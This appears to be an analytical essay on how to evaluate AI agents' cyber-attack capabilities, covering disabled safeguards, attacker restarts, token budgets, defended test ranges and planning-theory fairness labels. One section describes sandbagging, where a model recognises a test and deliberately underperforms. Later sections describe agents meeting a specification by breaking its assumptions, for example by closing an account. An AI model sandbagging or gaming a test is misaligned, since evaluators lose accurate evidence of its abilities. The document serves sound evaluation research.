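Whether evaluators should disable safeguards depends on the claim they want to support. OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If evaluators left the safeguards on and counted refusals as failures, the more capable model could get the lower score. The scores would describe the public product on that day, not what the model could do for an attacker who got past the refusals.

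Such an attacker may also be able to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models on its cyber tests by four to seven months. Safeguards on a closed model don't restrict someone who uses an open one of similar ability, so testing the closed model without safeguards gives earlier warning.

The twelfth GPT-6 Astra run stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, and AISI left it out. If AISI had counted it as a failure, the score would have been 11 of 12, and the lower confidence limit would have dropped from 76% to 66%. Leaving it out is right for a capability test, because the fault provides no evidence about whether the model can hack. It is also cautious, since it makes the model look more capable. In a reliability test, dropping interrupted runs would overstate the agent's reliability,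 because customers would still experience those interruptions. In both kinds of test, evaluators should decide which faults justify exclusion before they see how well the agent is doing.

### When an attacker can start again

Pass@k assumes that every attempt starts fresh. An agent that succeeds in 30% of runs has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But if the first failure ends the attacker's access, the chance stays at 30%.

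Real targets lie between these extremes. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure alerts the defenders and ends access with probability *q*. An attempt then fails without ending access with probability *x* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and the attacker succeeds within *n* attempts with probability

*p*(1 − *x*ⁿ) / (1 − *x*)

With *p* at 30% and up to ten attempts, this gives:

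| Chance that a failure ends access | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

A defender who catches half of all failed attempts cuts the attacker's chance of success by more than half. A capability test with no defender leaves *q* at zero, so converting its success rate to pass@10 assumes that nobody catches any failed attempts.

The 97% is also less certain than it looks. If the true success rate were 7%, the bottom of the interval for three successes in ten, at least one of ten fresh attempts would succeed only about half the time. Attempts on the same network may also fail for the same reasons, or an attacker may learn from each one.

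An attacker who doesn't mind which company to rob can restart by moving on to another one, even if each failure locks it out of that target. If an agent gets one attempt at each of 1,000 companies and has a 1% chance against each, it will break into ten of them on average. Somebody trying to shut down a particular hospital can't switch targets this way.

The average would still be ten successful attacks if the attacks weren't independent, but the actual number could vary much more. If all 1,000 companies used the same software, and the agent could succeed only through a flaw in it, the attack might work at almost all of them or almost none.

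*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. NCSC staff describe the tools as fast, exhaustive in their searches, quick to learn from failure and cheap to run at scale. The tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. Attackers can restart more often when attacks are cheap and persistent, but noise makes each failure more likely to end their access.

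Cost is another limit. A full-length run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The average cost of a success is the cost per run divided by the success rate. A model that cost $85 a run and succeeded 30% of the time would need $283 per success, while one that cost $1.19 a run and succeeded 1% of the time would need $119. The second case is hypothetical, as DeepSeek V4-Pro got nowhere near completing The Last Ones. But a low success rate isn't reassuring when attempts are cheap, because an attacker who can restart freely might prefer the less reliable model.

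### What a failure to elicit a capability proves

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but AISI acknowledges that the model might have solved it with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A failed run shows only that the model didn't succeed with one set-up and one budget.

A larger token budget can greatly improve a model's performance. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. Performance rose steadily with the token budget and showed no sign of levelling off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved it by up to 59%. An attacker needs no special skill to use more tokens. On AISI's separate suite of shorter tasks, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every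 attempt.

Evaluators can learn more from failed runs by recording how far the agent got. None of the seven models finished the corporate network attack, but at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 of 32 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the best single run at any budget reached 22. An evaluator who recorded only successes would have had no warning before a newer model first completed the attack in April 2026.

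Kaur provides a way to work out how much a failure should change an evaluator's mind. The key quantity is how often the same elicitation procedure succeeds on a model that is known to have the capability, which scientists call a positive control. Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model is equally likely to be capable or incapable, and an incapable model never succeeds. The evaluator then runs the procedure once and it fails:

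| Success rate on the positive control | Chance that the new model is capable after one failure | Failures needed to cut the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 2 |
| 30% | 41% | 13 |

Kaur bases the required strength of evidence on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds that the model is dangerous start out even, the evaluator needs to cut those odds 100-fold before releasing it. The evaluator may be able to run 13 full attempts, but can't tell whether the test needs two or 13 without knowing the success rate on a positive control. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none report how often those models succeed.

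Zero Energy shows why a control is useful. Its designers planted no route into the network, so if every model had failed, nobody could have been sure that a route existed. The Astra results show that one does. When another company's model fails on the same range, evaluators will at least know that the task is possible and that the test equipment works. But a control that nearly always succeeds may be more capable than the model under test, which could have the ability but need more help to show it.

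Evaluators must also count trials correctly. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a model 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial rather than 100, because the prompts depend on each other. For a second independent trial, evaluators have to start again with a different expert or random seed and no shared information. By the same logic, a run with thousands of commands on a simulated network is a single trial.

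### When a model recognises the test

All of these calculations assume that the model performs as well in the test as it would for an attacker. Sandbagging, in which a model detects the test and deliberately underperforms, breaks that assumption. It also breaks the assumption that runs are independent, because undetected sandbagging can make every run fail.

Suppose a capable model succeeds in 30% of runs when it tries, but there is a 20% chance that it holds back in every run. The evaluator again starts out thinking that the model is equally likely to be capable or incapable:

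| Failed runs | Chance that it is capable, if it always tries | Chance that it is capable, if it may hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 43% |
| 10 | 3% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 17% |

Ten failures are strong evidence that a model is incapable if it always tries. But if it may be holding back, another 90 failures add almost no evidence, because a capable model that is holding back would fail too.

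Kaur argues more generally, from a result in information theory, that if the model adopts a single strategy once it detects a test, no amount of testing can reveal more about its ability than that strategy does. Everything the evaluators observe passes through the strategy. A positive control can also mislead them. If the reference model tries its best and the new model doesn't, the procedure will look more sensitive than it is.

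To learn more, evaluators have to change whatever the failed runs have in common, for example by making the test harder to recognise. Kaur considers it an open question how well such adaptive methods can work for rare harms.

A model can hide an ability but can't easily fake one, so the twelve successful attacks on Zero Energy still count even if the model recognised the test. Evaluators only need to check that it didn't reach the goal by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

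Refusals are a simpler case of a model not trying. AISI reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and that a few repeated attempts overcame the refusals. If the evaluators had counted each refusal as a failure, they would have underestimated what the model could do for a user who retried.

### How developers and evaluators set the number of attempts

A safety framework is a company's published policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or needs extra protection. Frameworks often rely on an inability argument, which is the claim that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. The evidence for this claim includes how many attempts the model was given and how hard evaluators tried to elicit those capabilities.

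*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Companies also used phrases like "as appropriate" to keep discretion over important decisions, such as pausing development. The scores measure what the companies wrote down, so their practice could be better or worse.

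The same results can support opposite verdicts unless evaluators state both the number of runs and the rule for judging them. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of runs and evaluators run it ten times. They would call it dangerous 97% of the time if the rule is "at least one success", but only 15% of the time if the rule is "success in at least half the runs". The number of runs matters even when the rule is fixed. Under the "at least one success" rule, a model with a 5% success rate would be called dangerous 40% of the time with ten runs and more than 99% of the time with 100.

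AISI publishes more of these details. For its comparison of open and closed models, it gave each model ten runs on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and five attempts at each shorter task, with up to 2.5 million tokens. It did not specially optimise the open models' performance and warns that its results probably underestimate them slightly. It keeps the token limit for short tasks low so that it can compare models over time, because recent models would solve nearly all of them without the limit. The low limit is sensible for measuring a trend, but failing a task under it is poor evidence that a model can't do the task.

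Evaluators often have only a brief time before release to learn as much as possible about a new model, as the speaker explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's ranges. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin, and OpenAI published the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, on 17 November. Four days are enough for about six runs of median length one after another, so completing a dozen required running some in parallel. The schedule left little time to try other prompts or tools if the model had failed.

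The GPT-6.2 card places both models in that family at the Critical level. The AISI result supports that rating, and a positive finding like this doesn't need many attempts. Test details matter more when a company reports finding nothing. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models and found only one measurement reported with the exact numbers of both harmful results and tests. None of the documents reported how strongly the tests depended on each other.

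An older example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Testers collected five responses to each of 328 prompts, and the card reported that on four prompts the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This shows how many prompts could produce a harmful response, but not how often a single response was harmful. Judging what a persistent attacker could achieve requires the first measure, which is closer to pass@5 for harm, while estimating harm to ordinary users requires the second, which is closer to pass@1.

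### Should the test environment fight back?

One argument for testing dangerous capabilities in undefended environments is that the easier test is the more cautious one. A model that can't take over an unguarded network is unlikely to take over a guarded one. If a model fails in a defended test, evaluators don't know whether it lacked the skill or met an unusually good defender. The result may also go out of date when the security team changes or attackers find a way round the defence.

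Undefended tests are also easier to repeat, because every model faces the same network. Human defenders get tired, improve with practice and recognise attacks they have seen before, so a score against them depends on the defenders as well as the model.

Moreover, many real targets are poorly defended. The NCSC believes that organisations could prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen by following established good practice, which implies that the victims weren't doing so. The weakest companies matter most to an attacker who can choose among thousands, and an undefended test range may resemble them reasonably well.

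The case for defended environments has grown stronger as models have improved. AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to last, but the Astra models solved it the first time it was used. Both models had success rates of 100%, so those rates can't show which is better, though time and cost still can. After the Mythos Preview tests, AISI had already predicted that ranges without defences would stop distinguishing between the most capable models, and it plans to add active defenders.

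Defended tests are also necessary for deciding how to respond, because an undefended test gives the same result whether a security team would stop 95% of a model's attacks or 5%. If the team would stop 95%, companies should hire and train such teams. If it would stop only 5%, they need something else, and restricting access to the model becomes more urgent.

To get this information, evaluators would have to tell the model about the defenders and let the defenders act. Counting the alarms after an undefended test isn't enough. On AISI's earlier ranges, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so a model had no reason to avoid it. The model could behave very differently if one alarm might end the attack.

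The defender in such a test needn't be all-powerful, like the opponent in planning theory. In Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A simulated defender that reacted instantly and never made a mistake would be stronger than most real security teams, and a model that lost to it could still endanger the companies those teams protect.

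## Can one evaluation combine the assumptions?

A simulated network with a live security team also has slow servers and dropped connections, which the team doesn't control. If an evaluator treats the whole network as adversarial, the opponent can drop every connection, so no attack can succeed. If the evaluator treats it as fair, an attack that the agent keeps repeating must eventually get past the defenders. Planning researchers addressed the same problem by making a separate assumption about each action.

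### A label for each action

*Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (Geffner and Geffner, 2018) introduced dual FOND planning, which labels every action with more than one possible outcome as either fair or adversarial.

Their example is a contest on a grid with three rows and two columns. The agent starts in the middle of the left column, opposite an opponent, and has to reach the right column. It can cross only if the cell opposite is empty. When the agent moves up or down, it may travel zero, one or two cells, and the outcome is assumed to be fair. The opponent moves at most one cell per turn, and its moves are not assumed to be fair.

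The agent can solve this by moving up and down until the opponent is two rows away, too far to get back in time, and then crossing. If the opponent doesn't follow, the way is open even sooner. Using only one assumption would work badly here. If every move were adversarial, the agent's own moves could cover zero cells forever, so no plan would work. Treating every move as fair would let the agent wait for the opponent to wander off, which a real opponent would have no reason to do.

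A program can check such a plan by working backwards and marking states. It marks the goal, then repeatedly marks any state where the plan's action meets one of these conditions:

- The action is fair, and at least one of its outcomes is already marked.
- The action is adversarial, and all of its outcomes are already marked.

The plan works if the program ends up marking every state that the plan can reach.

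But labelling actions separately can hide coordination between them. D'Ippolito and colleagues describe an agent that flips two coins, one after the other, and picks both up to try again unless it gets two heads. Suppose the evaluator assumes only that each coin lands heads infinitely often and tails infinitely often. The coins could then alternate forever between heads then tails and tails then heads, so the agent would never get two heads. State-action fairness rules this out, because the agent keeps flipping the second coin in the state where the first shows heads, so the second must sometimes land heads too. An evaluator who labels two services as fair therefore needs to know that they don't take turns failing.

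### Fairness that depends on what the agent does

Some actions are fair only if the agent behaves in a certain way. For example, D'Ippolito and colleagues mention dice that are fair unless an action has loaded them. Rodriguez and colleagues handle such cases with rules of the form A/B, where A and B are sets of actions. The actions in A are fair as long as the agent takes the actions in B only finitely often. In LTL, the rule for an action a in A, a state s and a possible outcome s′ is:

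(□◇(s ∧ a) ∧ ¬□◇B) → □◇(s ∧ a ∧ ○s′)

Here □◇B means that the agent takes actions from B infinitely often. Without that part, the formula is just state-action fairness. Rodriguez and colleagues call this FOND+ planning and prove that it includes the simpler kinds as special cases:

- If there are no rules, every action is adversarial and the solutions are the strong plans.
- If one rule has every nondeterministic action in A and nothing in B, the solutions are the strong cyclic plans.
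- If one rule has only some of those actions in A and nothing in B, the result is dual FOND planning.

In practice, B can represent actions that count towards a rate limit. Suppose each visit to the registry's status page counts towards a limit, and the registry ignores submissions from anyone over it. The rule is then {submit}/{check status}. An agent that only submits will eventually file the document, but one that checks the status after every timeout may never do so, because it never stops checking and the registry can keep ignoring its submissions. If an agent checks a thousand times and then only submits, the rule again guarantees success. But the rule doesn't specify how long the agent must wait before its submissions work again, so anyone setting a deadline would have to find that out from the registry.

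Conditions on fairness can change a verdict. In another example from Rodriguez and colleagues, action *a* leads from the start to one of two states, and from either of them action *b* leads to the goal or back to the start. Action *a* can represent logging in through one of two servers, and *b* submitting. Only one policy is possible, and of the eight sets of rules they judge it under, it succeeds only under the three in which *b* is fair without conditions. If *b* is fair only once the agent stops taking *a*, the policy fails, because every failed submission forces the agent to log in again.

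Conditional rules also take less computation to reason about than arbitrary LTL assumptions. Deciding whether a FOND+ problem has a solution takes at most nondeterministic exponential time, compared with doubly exponential time for LTL planning in general. On one problem with 14 states, a general LTL tool ran for half an hour without finding an answer, while the FOND+ planner needed about a hundredth of a second. But that planner seems limited to problems with roughly a thousand states, far fewer than a coding agent can reach.

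### Opponents who know the plan

An ordinary strong cyclic plan can be so predictable that an opponent can trap the agent in a loop. *OBDD-Based Optimistic and Strong Cyclic Adversarial Planning* (Jensen, Veloso and Bowling, 2001) gives an example. At each step, the agent and an opponent simultaneously choose plus or minus, and the agent reaches the goal if the signs differ. The agent can try this in two places. In one, a failed attempt changes nothing. In the other, a failed attempt with minus leads to a dead end, so the agent always chooses plus there. An opponent who realises this will choose plus every time, and the agent will never reach the goal.

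An ordinary strong cyclic planner accepts the risky place because each attempt there could succeed. Jensen and colleagues changed the algorithm to remove any state where one of the opponent's moves defeats every action the plan allows. If the agent chooses at random among the plan's actions in the remaining states, it reaches the goal with probability one, even against an opponent who knows the plan. In a larger version of the example with *N* states, the ordinary plan's worst-case chance of success is below (2/3)^(*N*/2 − 1), which is under 3% for 20 states. Finding the safer plan took about twice as long.

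Choosing at random helps only if the opponent has to commit before seeing the agent's choice. Suppose a security filter blocks either the registry's web form or its email address each morning. An agent that always uses the form could be shut out forever, but one that picks by coin toss each day has a 99.9% chance of getting through at least once in ten days. If the filter can instead wait for a request to arrive and then block it, the coin toss doesn't help. An evaluator who labels an action adversarial should therefore also specify what the opponent can see.

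### Passing a test by breaking its assumptions

A test with assumptions needs a rule for runs in which they turn out to be false. Under the obvious rule, that the agent must succeed if the assumptions hold, an agent can also pass by making them false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this problem with a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by winning or by injuring a player.

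Suppose an evaluator similarly requires the agent to file the document if its account stays open. If the registry has a *close account* button, an agent that clicks it meets the requirement without filing anything. *Force submit* also meets the requirement every time, because it either files the document or locks the account. Evaluators can make this mistake without writing formulas, for example by discarding every run that ends in a locked account as a fault in the test environment.

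*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) guards against part of the problem by accepting an assumption only if the environment can satisfy it whatever the agent does. Fairness qualifies, because the environment can always rotate through an action's outcomes. "The account stays open" doesn't qualify if the agent can close the account. It would qualify if there were no *close account* button, because the registry could accept every forced submission, but the evaluator would still have ruled out the main danger of forcing, which is a locked account. A simple remedy is to keep a locked account as a possible outcome and count it as a failure.

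An agent might also benefit from stopping early. Suppose the evaluator assumes that the registry will eventually accept a submission, but the agent gives up after one timeout. Because the registry accepted nothing during the run, the assumption appears false, which seems to excuse the agent's failure. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) prevents this by letting the environment satisfy the assumption after the agent has stopped.

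Even an agent that doesn't cause the problem has no incentive to cope with it under the obvious rule. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. If one plane too many arrives, the system could stop serving every plane and still meet its specification. They compare several ways to value the four possible results, three of which are shown here:

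| Assumptions | Agent | Obvious rule | Rule that rewards success | Cooperative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Succeeds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hold | Fails | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Broken | Succeeds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Broken | Fails | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of the values within each column matters. Under the rule that rewards success, an agent has a reason to keep trying after something unexpected happens, but an agent that is going to fail anyway still gains by breaking an assumption. The cooperative rule removes that gain, but it also gives the lowest value to an agent that fails because of an outage it didn't cause. An evaluator who uses this rule should first check the run's record to see whether the agent caused the violation.

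### Doing the best that the environment allows

Even when no strategy can guarantee success, some are better than others. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) starts from the idea that an agent in this position should at least avoid strategies that prevent success. (LTLf is a version of LTL for finite traces.) One strategy dominates another if it succeeds in every environment where the other does and in at least one more. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy dominates it.

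*LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) proves that a best-effort strategy always exists. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) notes that if any strategy guarantees success, the best-effort strategies are exactly the ones that guarantee it.

In *Synthesizing Strategies under Expected and Exceptional Environment Behaviors*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues apply this idea to an agent with two models of its environment, one for normal conditions and one that adds rare faults. In their example, a robot must get from a lobby to the roof before its battery runs out after 20 steps. The main elevator normally comes within five steps. A service elevator is 11 steps away and comes at an unpredictable time. In exceptional conditions, one of the two may be broken.

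A robot that waits by the main elevator until its battery dies will succeed in normal conditions but fail if that elevator is broken. If it instead waits five steps and then walks to the service elevator, it will still succeed in normal conditions and may also succeed in exceptional ones. Aminof and colleagues prove that whenever some strategy guarantees success in normal conditions, there is a strategy that does so and also makes a best effort in exceptional ones.

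Evaluators can therefore require an agent to succeed under both assumptions without asking for the impossible. For example, if the registry normally times out at most twice, "submit until filed" and "submit three times, then draft and send" both work in normal conditions. When the submission page is down, only an agent that switches to drafting can file the document.

The theorem covers only whether the agent succeeds, so a best-effort strategy may be slow or expensive. Best effort is also an easy standard to meet. The robot could wait eight steps instead of five and still be making a best effort, because the service elevator might arrive at a time that suits the longer wait. To choose between such strategies, an evaluator needs probabilities. Aminof and colleagues cite research by Bruyère and others on strategies that guarantee a minimum result against an adversary and maximise the average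 result in a stochastic environment.

### A mixed specification for the filing task

None of these papers specifies a test for a language-model agent. The specification below illustrates how evaluators could write one, using invented details. The registry is less reliable than in the original example. A draft may fail to save, and *send* returns "busy" if a clerk has the record open.

| Source of variation | Label | Evidence for the label |
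|---|---|---|
| Documents differ in length and layout | Stochastic | The test draws them at random from last year's filings |
| A draft may fail to save | Fault-limited, with at most two failures per run | Server logs show no more than two failures in any hour, and runs are shorter than that |
| *Send* may return "busy" | Fair | Clerks always close records in the end, but nobody has measured how long they take |
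| *Submit* may fail | Adversarial | A security filter blocks automated submissions, and its operators update it when one gets through |
| *Force submit* may lock the account | Adversarial | Nobody can unlock the account, and nobody knows how often this agent would trigger a lock |

The opponent can see each action before choosing its outcome. The three policies are the familiar ones, except that the agent now repeats *draft* until the draft is saved and *send* until the document is filed. These are the results, where passing means that the agent is certain to file the document eventually:

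| Policy | Everything fair | Everything adversarial | Mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force submit | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Submit until filed | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Draft, then send | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Treating everything as fair gives the same result to a policy that the filter can block forever and one that it can't. Treating everything as adversarial fails all three policies, because the opponent can keep the record open forever. Only the mixed labels distinguish "draft, then send" from the other two.

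The marking procedure shows why it passes. The program first marks "filed", the goal. It then marks "drafted", because *send* is fair and may lead to "filed". After two failed drafts, the next one must be saved, so the program marks the state with two failures, then the state with one, and finally the start. For "submit until filed", the program can't mark "unfiled", because the opponent can keep the agent there.

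A real test also needs a deadline, and a fairness assumption can't determine a score for a run that ends. Suppose the agent can take eight actions. The opponent can make the first two drafts fail, but the third succeeds, which leaves five attempts to send. If an open record blocks each attempt with 30% probability, independently, the agent files the document 99.8% of the time. At 70%, the figure drops to 83%. The evaluator could report both figures next to the pass, or could measure how long clerks keep the record open and label its availability stochastic instead of fair.

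The label on drafts could also be wrong. If a third draft fails, the evaluator should keep the run, because it shows how the agent copes with something its designers didn't expect. A good agent might ask a person for help. Bloem and colleagues describe control systems that call a human operator before the environment can make failure unavoidable.

### What the labels cost and who should choose them

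Evaluators can check three short policies by hand. To check a language-model agent, they would have to run it many times, search for the opponent's most damaging choices and record which states the agent reaches. Each adversarial label adds choices to that search, and someone has to collect and update data for each stochastic or fault-limited label. If the filter's operators change its rules or the registry moves to new servers, the old evidence may no longer support the labels.

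Some labels affect the verdict much more than others. If the evaluator relabels *submit* as fair, "submit until filed" passes. If the evaluator relabels *send* as adversarial, nothing passes. Relabelling failed drafts from fault-limited to fair changes no verdicts. An evaluator with little time should therefore investigate the filter and the clerks before collecting more data on drafts.

An agent's developer has an interest in calling its failures "unfair" or its obstacles "fair". The people who choose the labels should therefore fix and publish them before seeing any results, and preferably should not work for the developer. The registry's staff may know best how long records stay open, and its security team may know best what the filter can do. If nobody has evidence, the cautious label is "adversarial" for a tenant's lease and "favourable" for a forged deed.

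Evaluators could also leave part of the decision to the people who rely on the result. Bloem and colleagues report that Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann found a way to compute assumptions under which an otherwise impossible task becomes achievable, while keeping those assumptions as weak as possible. An evaluation could similarly report what has to be true for each policy to succeed:

| Policy | What has to be true |
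|---|---|
| Force submit | The registry accepts the forced submission |
| Submit until filed | The filter doesn't block the agent forever |
| Draft, then send | Drafts don't fail forever, and clerks eventually close the record |

A law firm that knows the registry's clerks could then judge for itself whether to trust an agent that drafts and sends, even if the evaluator has never met the clerks.
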